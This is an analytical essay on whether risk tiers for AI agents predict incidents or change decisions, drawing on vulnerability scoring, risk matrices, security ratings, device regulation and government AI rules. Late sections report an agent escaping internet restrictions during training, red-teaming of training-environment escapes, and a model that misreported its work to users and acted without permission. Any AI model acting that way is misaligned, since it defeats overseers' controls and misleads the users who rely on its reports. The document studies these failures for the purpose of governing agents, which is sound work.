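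| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS in the first period and slightly worse in the second, but the second period had only 11 cases, too few to show which score is better. Over both periods, CVSS caught 9 of 51 cases and EPSS caught 19, while a random choice would have caught between two and three. CVSS therefore seems to contain some information about attacks, a more favorable conclusion than Allodi and Massacci's.

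EPSS also looks weaker here than in its developers' figures. One likely reason is that the developers count all published flaws, including old ones that criminals have attacked for years and will probably attack again next month. Martinuz and Ceravolo used only recent flaws and excluded any that CISA had already listed. Assessing a new agent before launch is more like this harder test, because the agent has no history.

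CVSS also gives too many flaws the same score to be useful here. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the team's list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by publication date, so the date decided most of the list. If every tie had been broken in CVSS's favour, it would have caught 9 flaws instead of 5, still well below 16. An agent scheme that puts many agents in its top tier has a similar problem.

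The results also depended on who did the scoring, as expected from the inconsistencies Wunder and colleagues found among CVSS users. When Martinuz and Ceravolo kept only the national database's scores, CVSS caught one of the 40 flaws in 2025 and none of the 11 in 2026.

### Severity and likelihood are different quantities

The two scores picked very different flaws. In the 2025 group, each list had 1,919 flaws, and only 268 were on both. The scores for one flaw from December 2025 moved in opposite directions. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30, the national database had rated it 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. In March 2026, CISA listed it as exploited.

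Teams need both likelihood and severity to decide which flaws to fix first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate the damage from an attack or account for an organisation's own defences. Suppose flaw A has a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, and flaw B has a 40% chance of causing a $5,000 loss. A team that ranked by likelihood would fix B first, although A's expected loss is $10,000 and B's is $2,000. If A's chance were only 0.1%, its expected loss would be $500, and B should come first even though A could cause a larger loss. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes defenders who combine CVSS and EPSS for this reason.

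Most agent schemes mainly grade severity, as vulnerability scoring did before EPSS. Agents are also harder to learn about than software flaws. The same software flaw exists in thousands of companies, so an attack on one is evidence for all the others, whereas two companies can connect the same agent to quite different systems. Sensors can record attempted attacks even on protected computers, so controls hide less of the outcome than they do with agents. EPSS also predicts only what attackers will do, while most of the harm that agents have caused in ordinary use involved no attacker.

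### The dispute over risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Khoo and colleagues' framework for agents uses the same two factors, grading each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) observed that risk matrices were popular in fields from counter-terrorism to highway construction, but few researchers had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He also showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than random guessing when more likely risks tend to be less severe.

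For example, suppose an organisation uses a matrix with four cells and counts a yearly likelihood of 50% or more as high, and a loss of $500,000 or more as high. It rates an agent high risk if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Agent | Chance of a loss in a year | Size of the loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $150,000 | $90,000 | Medium |
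| B | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Agent B has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. The three agents follow the pattern in Cox's example, in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises:

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

Here severity is the loss in millions of dollars. Any agent on this line has an expected loss of $125,000 or less if it is rated medium, and more than $125,000 if it is rated low. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of medium and low agents on the line in the wrong order, because it gives a low rating to an agent just under both cutoffs and ignores how far agents A and C fall below one of them.

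This pattern is plausible for agents. An organisation that limits its most powerful agents will make their failures rarer, but it may let a refund agent make small mistakes every week. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect the pattern to be common because risk management concentrates on making severe events rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues nevertheless defend matrices for rough sorting. They placed 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood on a matrix, using Canadian data on how often each occurred. Likelihood and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Yet every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. They had to invent extra cases to produce an error. One invented infection with a calculated risk of 0.21 was then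 rated medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated low.

The real infections were an easy test because their frequencies ranged from less than one in a million to 90%. Even so, the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The test also didn't compare the matrix with recorded harm. Vatanpour and colleagues calculated the "true" risk by multiplying each infection's frequency by a severity value they chose themselves, such as 100,000 for HIV and 100 for the Epstein-Barr virus. The matrix mostly agreed with these more detailed scores, which also relied on their judgement.

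They advise using a matrix to inform a decision but not to determine it. Defenders also value matrices because they are quick to use and give people from different professions something to discuss. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post critical of matrices, accepts that simple scores can beat intuition if someone checks their predictions against reality.

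Better-defined grades would remove the worst errors. Suppose each grade covers a tenfold range, so that severity 1 means a loss of $100 to $1,000 and severity 2 means $1,000 to $10,000, and likelihood grades work the same way. If the organisation adds the two grades, an agent whose total is at least 2 points higher always has the larger expected loss. Agents with closer totals can still be ranked in the wrong order. The totals are good enough to separate a meeting scheduler from a trading agent, but not to decide which of two refund agents needs an outside review.

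### Security ratings and later breaches

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate other organisations' security from the outside. They scan for problems such as outdated software, badly configured email and infected computers, and combine the results into one score. Buyers use the scores to choose suppliers, and insurers use them to set terms. Like agent tiers, these ratings cover a whole system and combine many features, but software collects the evidence, so the organisation being rated does not fill in a form.

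The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with its own clients' insurance records. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, from 2022, covers about 12,000 organisations and takes each rating from the start of the year, before any incident in that year. On average, 2.35% had an incident per year. The risk rose as the rating fell:

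| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

Marsh McLennan also found a fault in the formula, which it could not have done without the separate grades. The overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor, behind four of its own components, including how quickly a company installs security updates. Bitsight had given those components too little weight and said it would revise the formula.

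Neither company discloses who paid for the study. Bitsight supplied the ratings and publishes the paper to promote them, but it had no access to the incident records.

A bigger concern is that the comparison doesn't adjust for company size. A large company has more computers that criminals can attack and in which a scan can find faults, so a low rating may partly reflect size. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes a similar study with Marsh McLennan, in which five of the nine team members worked for SecurityScorecard. Seven of the rating's components predicted incidents, but the incident rate was also 1.6% among companies with revenue below $100 million and 9.9% among those above $1 billion. That roughly sixfold difference is larger than the gap between Bitsight's top and bottom bands.

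Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, measured how much ratings add to such basic facts. They trained models on 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas, and tested how often each model gave a breached company a higher risk score than an unbreached one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

- With only a company's sector and number of employees, the model succeeded 76.5% of the time.
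- With Bitsight's ratings as well, it succeeded 77.8% of the time.
- With data on the company's suppliers too, it succeeded 78.8% of the time.

So the ratings improved on size and sector, which anyone could look up, by just 1.3 percentage points. Size and sector may seem more predictive than they are, because hospitals are legally required to report breaches and journalists pay more attention to large companies. Bitsight provided data and feedback, and a laboratory at MIT partly funded one of the researchers.

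To account for hospital size, Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, compared each hospital with itself over time. A hospital's size hardly changes from year to year, so it can't easily explain their result. Each additional point in a hospital's Bitsight rating was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45% lower odds over 100 points. The effect is still uncertain, and the paper's estimates of the actual probability of a breach are unreliable because Choi and Johnson deliberately included a high share of breached hospitals in the sample. Bitsight supplied the ratings but no money, though Johnson had been an early adviser to the company and held options in it.

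The studies suggest that ratings predict breaches, but much of their apparent predictive power may come from simpler facts. A test of agent tiers should therefore compare them with simpler facts too. If the number of tasks an agent performs each month predicts incidents as well as a twelve-part questionnaire does, the questionnaire adds little. Outsiders would also need to see the scoring formula. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) notes that rating companies keep their formulas secret, so customers can't easily tell which improvements would raise their score.

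### Medical devices and recalls

Medical device regulation is the nearest match to agent tiering in that officials assign a class before a product reaches the market, and the class determines how closely they examine it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts tongue depressors in class I, powered wheelchairs in class II and implanted pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A class II device usually goes through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

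Early studies suggested that medical devices given lighter review were more dangerous. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through the lighter 510(k) process. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites another study, in which recalls amounted to 17.8% of 510(k) devices and 1.6% of devices with premarket approval, a ratio of 11.5.

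Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found the opposite. They followed all 28,556 devices that reached the US market by either route from 2008 to 2017, until the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

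Adjusted for time on the market, the recall rate for devices with premarket approval was 2.7 times the rate for devices cleared through the 510(k) process, and the rate of the most serious recalls was 7.3 times as high. Zuckerman and colleagues' figure is compatible with this, because 99% of devices came through the 510(k) process.

The ratio of 11.5 is harder to reconcile, and seems to result from a disagreement about what counts as one device. When a maker changes a device that has premarket approval, it files a supplement to the original approval. Dubin and colleagues counted only originals, about 31 a year, and suspect that earlier researchers counted each supplement as a separate device, which would make recalls look rare. But leaving supplements out may make recalls look too common, because a pacemaker with 50 supplements counts as one device even though each change could introduce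 a fault. A significant change to a 510(k) device, by contrast, requires a new application and so counts as a new device. Anyone testing agent tiers will have to decide whether an agent that its developers update every week counts as one agent or as a new agent after each update.

Stricter review also makes the comparison harder to interpret, in the same ways that controls do for agents. Clinical trials should keep some faulty devices off the market, which would lower the recall rate in the top class. The FDA also requires follow-up studies more often for devices in that class, which would raise the rate by revealing more faults. The ratio of 2.7 reflects both effects as well as the devices' underlying danger, and the data can't separate them.

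Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues judge that a metal hip implant with a recall of moderate severity did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler with a recall in the most serious category. The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant, withdrew it after major safety concerns without a formal recall.

Even if the classes rank devices correctly, recall rates still differ widely within each class. Makers recalled 2.6% of 510(k) devices for physical medicine and 16.1% of those for radiology, though both groups went through the same process. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2% for 510(k) devices in plastic surgery. A regulator that relied on class alone would miss this variation, although the records that show it are public.

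### What the better predictors had in common

| Score | Question | Recorded outcomes | Fitted to outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS | Will attackers exploit this flaw within 30 days? | About 12,000 exploited flaws a month | Yes, in five versions since 2019 |
| Security ratings | How good does this company's security look from outside? | Roughly 250 to 1,300 in each study | Partly |
| Device classes | How badly could this device harm a patient? | 3,096 recalled devices in one study | No |
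| CVSS | How severe is this flaw? | The same attacks as EPSS | No |
| Agent tiers | How much harm could this agent do, and how likely is it? | A few hundred public reports | No |

EPSS predicts a clear yes-or-no outcome within a set period, and its developers have thousands of outcomes to learn from each month. They also keep refitting the model. They found that the unchanged third version had become slightly less accurate over two years because attackers and software had changed. Security ratings are also being tied more closely to outcomes. *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2024) describes SecurityScorecard's work to align its scores more closely with the likelihood of a breach.

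CVSS shows that having plenty of data on attacks to compare scores with is not enough if the formula isn't fitted to that data. The medical device classes show that a judgement made in advance can still be useful without being fitted to data, at least when the categories are as far apart as a wheelchair and a pacemaker.

Agent tiering currently lacks all three of EPSS's advantages. It combines the risks of accidents, attacks, data leaks and bad advice over an unlimited period, and public incident records are too incomplete to fit its weights, let alone refit them.

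An organisation could nevertheless create all three for a narrower question. A shop with a refund agent could ask whether staff will have to correct a given refund within 30 days. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 1 in 100 wrong, the shop would have about 100 errors after a month, if staff find them. That is enough to fit a score with ten features, by the rule of thumb of ten incidents per weight, and the shop could refit the score whenever the vendor changed the underlying model. Such a score could not predict a deleted database, which may happen once or never. The shop would still have to judge the severity of that kind of harm in advance and limit what the agent can do.

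## Does tiering change decisions, or only record them?

Tiering can prevent some incidents even if it predicts them badly, as long as it makes an organisation check agents that it would otherwise have approved without checking. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 agents have a serious flaw that a thorough test would find. If the company puts 20 agents in the top tier at random and tests only those, it will find about two of the ten flawed agents. The benefit comes from the test, because the tiers were assigned at random. If a high tier had no consequences, the company would find none of the flawed agents, even with a perfect ranking of all 100.

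Companies rarely publish their decisions about agents, so the best evidence comes from governments, which have sorted automated systems by risk for years and release some of the results. Most of these systems are not agents, but officials face the same choice of whether to act on a risk rating or only record it.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or assessments that feed into those decisions. Before a system goes live, the department must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about risks and safeguards. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 safeguard questions are worth up to 77. Up to 55 of the risk points come from questions about data, and up to 52 come from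 questions about impact, such as effects on rights, health and income. The other risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

The share of the 169 points determines one of four impact levels, and the level determines the department's duties. The duties in this table are those of the original 2019 directive:

| Level | Share of risk points | Expert peer reviews | Who makes the final decision | Approval to operate |
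|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

The government has revised the scheme since then, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level. Other duties apply at every level, including legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge decisions.

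A project that gets at least 80% of the attainable safeguard points has 15% deducted from its risk score, and a project below 80% gets no deduction. For example, a risk score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. A project with that score stays at Level III if it has 61 of the 77 safeguard points, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, which is Level II. Under the 2019 duties, one extra point for a well-documented consultation could therefore have removed the requirement that a person make the final decision.

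Adding up points also lets low scores offset high ones, as averaging does. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision, and zero in every other area, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. A real system with such serious effects would probably score points in other areas too.

A more practical problem is that departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because it gives no credit. But on questions about risk, a department that has never looked into a danger can get a lower risk score than one that looked and found it. Departments must repeat the assessment just before launch, which should resolve some of the unknowns.

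Early on, departments had submitted only one assessment, and that one came from the Treasury Board itself, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The article also relays criticism that a questionnaire is a weak evaluation tool and that the score leaves room for interpretation. A later consultation paper, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges.

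Officials have responded by changing the scheme's questions, duties and scoring several times, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. These changes suggest that the government learns from the scheme, but they also make scores from different years hard to compare.

There appears to be no published study of whether the assessments changed what departments built, and the public record would be a poor basis for one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the final results before a system enters production. A department that abandoned a project because of a high score would have no final results to release, so the record would omit the clearest cases of an assessment changing a decision.

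### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has no tiers, but employers classify their own tools as covered or not, and their duties depend on the result. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered automated tool for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and notify applicants. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

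For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a published audit may use no covered tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have withheld a bad result. If 36 of the employers used covered tools, the 18 audits would represent half of them, but if 360 did, the share would be only 5%. The paper calls this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

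Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, which means that the tool selected each group more than 80% as often as the group it selected most. US agencies use that threshold as a rule of thumb when enforcing discrimination law. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them, because fines come to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while published evidence of discrimination could lead to a costlier lawsuit. An employer can also publish an alarming ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

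In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary, reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years and that staff correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. Enforcement depends on complaints, but applicants can rarely tell whether a tool is covered, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers comply.

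The Comptroller has also examined the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The increase could reflect more tools, more thorough reporting, or both.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies provide more direct evidence that a label can change which AI systems stay in use. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems.

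For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had responded to the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, and it reported on the safeguards for the 90 it kept. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements. Officials might have dropped some of these systems anyway, but the withdrawals coincided with a deadline that carried a consequence. The Canadian and New York records don't show similar withdrawals.

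Other agencies changed the label instead. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares agencies' 2024 and 2025 inventories of AI uses. The number of high-risk uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of all uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Among the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept their high-risk status, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The 32 included nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and some of the downgraded systems help sort threats reported to FBI field offices.

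The definition had changed between the two inventories. In 2024, the riskier category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. In 2025, it covered AI that serves as "the principal basis" for one, and agencies cited this test for more than half of the downgrades. They also listed 110 uses that they had presumed were high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision at all.

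The federal test has the same weakness as New York's. Both depend on how much weight people give to a system's output, and an organisation can describe that weight differently without changing the software. An agent that only makes recommendations could formally fall outside either rule even if its reviewers accepted nearly all of them. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

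Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An official who approves a system without that information can't have based the decision on it. However, a safeguard may exist even if its field is empty, and Veterans Affairs, which has most of the high-impact uses, filled in its fields around the deadline.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard if requiring it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report information about their waivers, but no government-wide total appears to be public. Exceptions were common under the previous policy. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports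 that 206 uses received an extra year to comply.

### When paperwork replaces safety

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the classic account of how checking can lose its purpose. Organisations under pressure to prove that they are well run build systems that an auditor can inspect. The auditor then checks those systems rather than the work itself, because they are easier to inspect, and everyone takes comfort from the result. Power describes two ways this goes wrong. The paperwork may have no connection to the work, as it would if a team filled in a risk form after its managers had already announced the agent's launch date. Or people may reshape the work to suit the paperwork, as they would if a team adjusted its answers until an agent scored 59, just below a top tier that starts at 60.

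Drew Rae and David Provan (2019) apply a similar idea to industrial accidents in *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work*. "Safety work" is what organisations do in the name of safety, such as assessments, meetings and reports. The "safety of work" is whether the job hurts anyone. Safety work can satisfy a regulator or reassure managers without changing the hazard. It also takes time. If each risk form takes two hours, 100 forms use half of the 400 review hours in the earlier example before anyone has tested an agent.

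The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, in 2006 shows how serious the problem can be. It caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the main fire danger and that the manufacturer had left open about 40% of the hazards it identified. Many of those involved had treated the exercise as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for some 30 years must be safe.

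Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. So his review supports the critics' account of how paperwork fails, but not the conclusion that organisations should stop using it.

Defenders of tiering argue that it forces people to think about risk before they commit to deployment. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) discuss the most advanced AI systems, but their argument also applies to ordinary agents. They argue that tiers make a company identify possible harms, say in advance which risks it will not accept, and decide how it will respond. If safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, the company should not deploy the system. Without limits set in advance, the people who want to launch can decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the assessment results.

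Tiering records who accepted the risk and forces an organisation to count its agents. Published records also let outsiders check what changed. Brookings could find the 32 downgrades only because agencies had published labels two years in a row, and it could have matched more uses if every agency had given each use a permanent identifier. The case-control study described earlier would also depend on old intake forms.

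This reply is a better defence of records than of tiers. A plain register of agents, listing each one's owner, permissions and approval date, would provide the names, the inventory and most of the material for later research without any score. A tier adds the commitment to act, which has no value if the organisation never carries it out.

### How to tell the two apart

An organisation, or an outsider with access to its files, could look for these signs that tiers affect decisions:

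- **Approvers refuse some agents, or teams withdraw them after scoring.** If nobody has refused one in several years, the process may be a formality, although teams may also have learned not to propose agents that would fail.
- **Agents go live with fewer permissions than their teams requested.** For example, the team behind a refund agent might ask for unlimited payments and get a limit of $50. This sign is visible only if the organisation keeps the original request.
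- **Someone revises tiers after an incident.** When one agent deletes live data, assessors should rescore the other agents that can reach live data as well as the one that failed.
- **A lower tier follows a change to the agent.** A new payment limit is a good reason to downgrade an agent. A new description of the same agent is not.
- **The assessment is older than the decision.** A form that the team completed after launch can't have influenced the launch.

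These signs can be faked, and a high refusal rate may mean only that reviewers are timid. An experiment would be more convincing evidence of whether tiers change decisions. An organisation could take the files of past top-tier agents, hide the tier in a random half of them, and ask approvers who don't know the cases what permissions they would grant. Suppose approvers cut permissions for 30% of agents when the tier is hidden and 60% when it is shown. By the formula used earlier for comparing incident rates, about 40 files in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The experiment would not show whether seeing the tier leads to better decisions.

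### Banning certain permissions

An organisation can also make decisions about agents without combining their risks into a total score. The simplest way is to forbid some permissions outright, for instance by allowing no agent to delete live data or make a payment above a set limit. Nobody then has to agree on an agent's overall risk, and low risk scores on other factors can't offset a dangerous permission. A software-enforced ban on deletion without a person's confirmation would probably have stopped both the Replit and the OpenClaw incidents, but not the one at Meta, where an internal agent allegedly gave harmful advice.

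A ban requires people to know in advance which actions are intolerable and software to block them, and that software can fail. OpenAI's policy, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. In September 2026, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment to find such gaps first.

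Managers can also make exceptions, which makes a ban closer to a strong default. The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits some uses of AI, such as relying solely on its output to arrest someone. A revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, "including prohibited uses", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and can't override the law or government-wide policy.

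### Decision trees

A decision tree turns a few answers directly into an action. Security teams use one called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed as an alternative to ranking software flaws by CVSS score. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a version with four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how far essential services and public well-being depend on the affected system. Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four instructions, from routine monitoring to immediate action.

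A decision tree for agents might start with three questions: can the agent do anything that staff cannot undo, do strangers write any of the material it reads, and does software limit the possible loss? For the refund agent, the first two answers are yes. If software doesn't limit the loss, a person must approve every payment. If it does, the agent may pay small refunds alone after it passes tests for prompt injection. Anyone who disagrees can point to the branch they would change, which is harder to do with a total score of 37.5.

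The method works only with a few questions, because a branch for every combination of Liu and colleagues' twelve grades would be unmanageable. The designers therefore have to leave out most features, and they may leave out one that matters. Assessors can still disagree about the answers, such as whether staff can "undo" a payment that a bank sometimes recovers. The instruction at the end of each branch is also a judgement, like a weight or a cut-off, and somebody should check it against later incidents.

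### Testing the agent itself

In autumn 2026, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both models would have received the same grades on a form that lists permissions, data and memory.

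The case is good evidence that tests can change a decision, but weaker evidence that they would do so when safety conflicts with profit, because a model that misleads its users is also a poor product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as ordinary business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

Testing requires realistic tasks, people who know how to attack an agent, and somebody with the authority to stop a launch. A developer's tests miss rare failures and cover the model only in the developer's own setting. A customer may connect the same model to a database that no tester saw, and small details of an agent's surroundings made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' reconstructions. The customer would therefore have to run its own tests and repeat them when the model changes.

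### Written safety arguments

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this agent cannot lose more than $20,000 in an attack", and sets out the evidence and reasoning for it. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool stops after $10,000 of refunds a day, and staff check the payments every morning and can switch the agent off. An attack could then use up one day's limit and, at worst, the next day's before staff intervene, for a total loss of $20,000. If nobody checks at weekends, an attack that starts on Friday could cost $40,000 by Monday morning. Readers can see from the written argument that the claim depends on the daily check, which they could not see from a risk score.

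In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities can emerge as models improve. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

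By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. The reviews consider several layers of protection together, since the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that a sandbox alone was not enough. People who sign ordinary risk forms often face no consequences for doing so, and the vetoes and the link to performance reviews address this weakness. However, the reviewers are managers at the company that wants to train and sell the model, and OpenAI has not published how often they have refused.

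A safety case also fails if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe, as many of those involved with the Nimrod did. It is the most expensive of these methods because it needs a reviewer with enough time and expertise to look for hazards the writers left out. A company with 100 agents could not afford a good safety case for each, so it would have to choose which agents get one. A short list of dangerous permissions might be enough to make that choice, but the list would itself divide the agents into two tiers.
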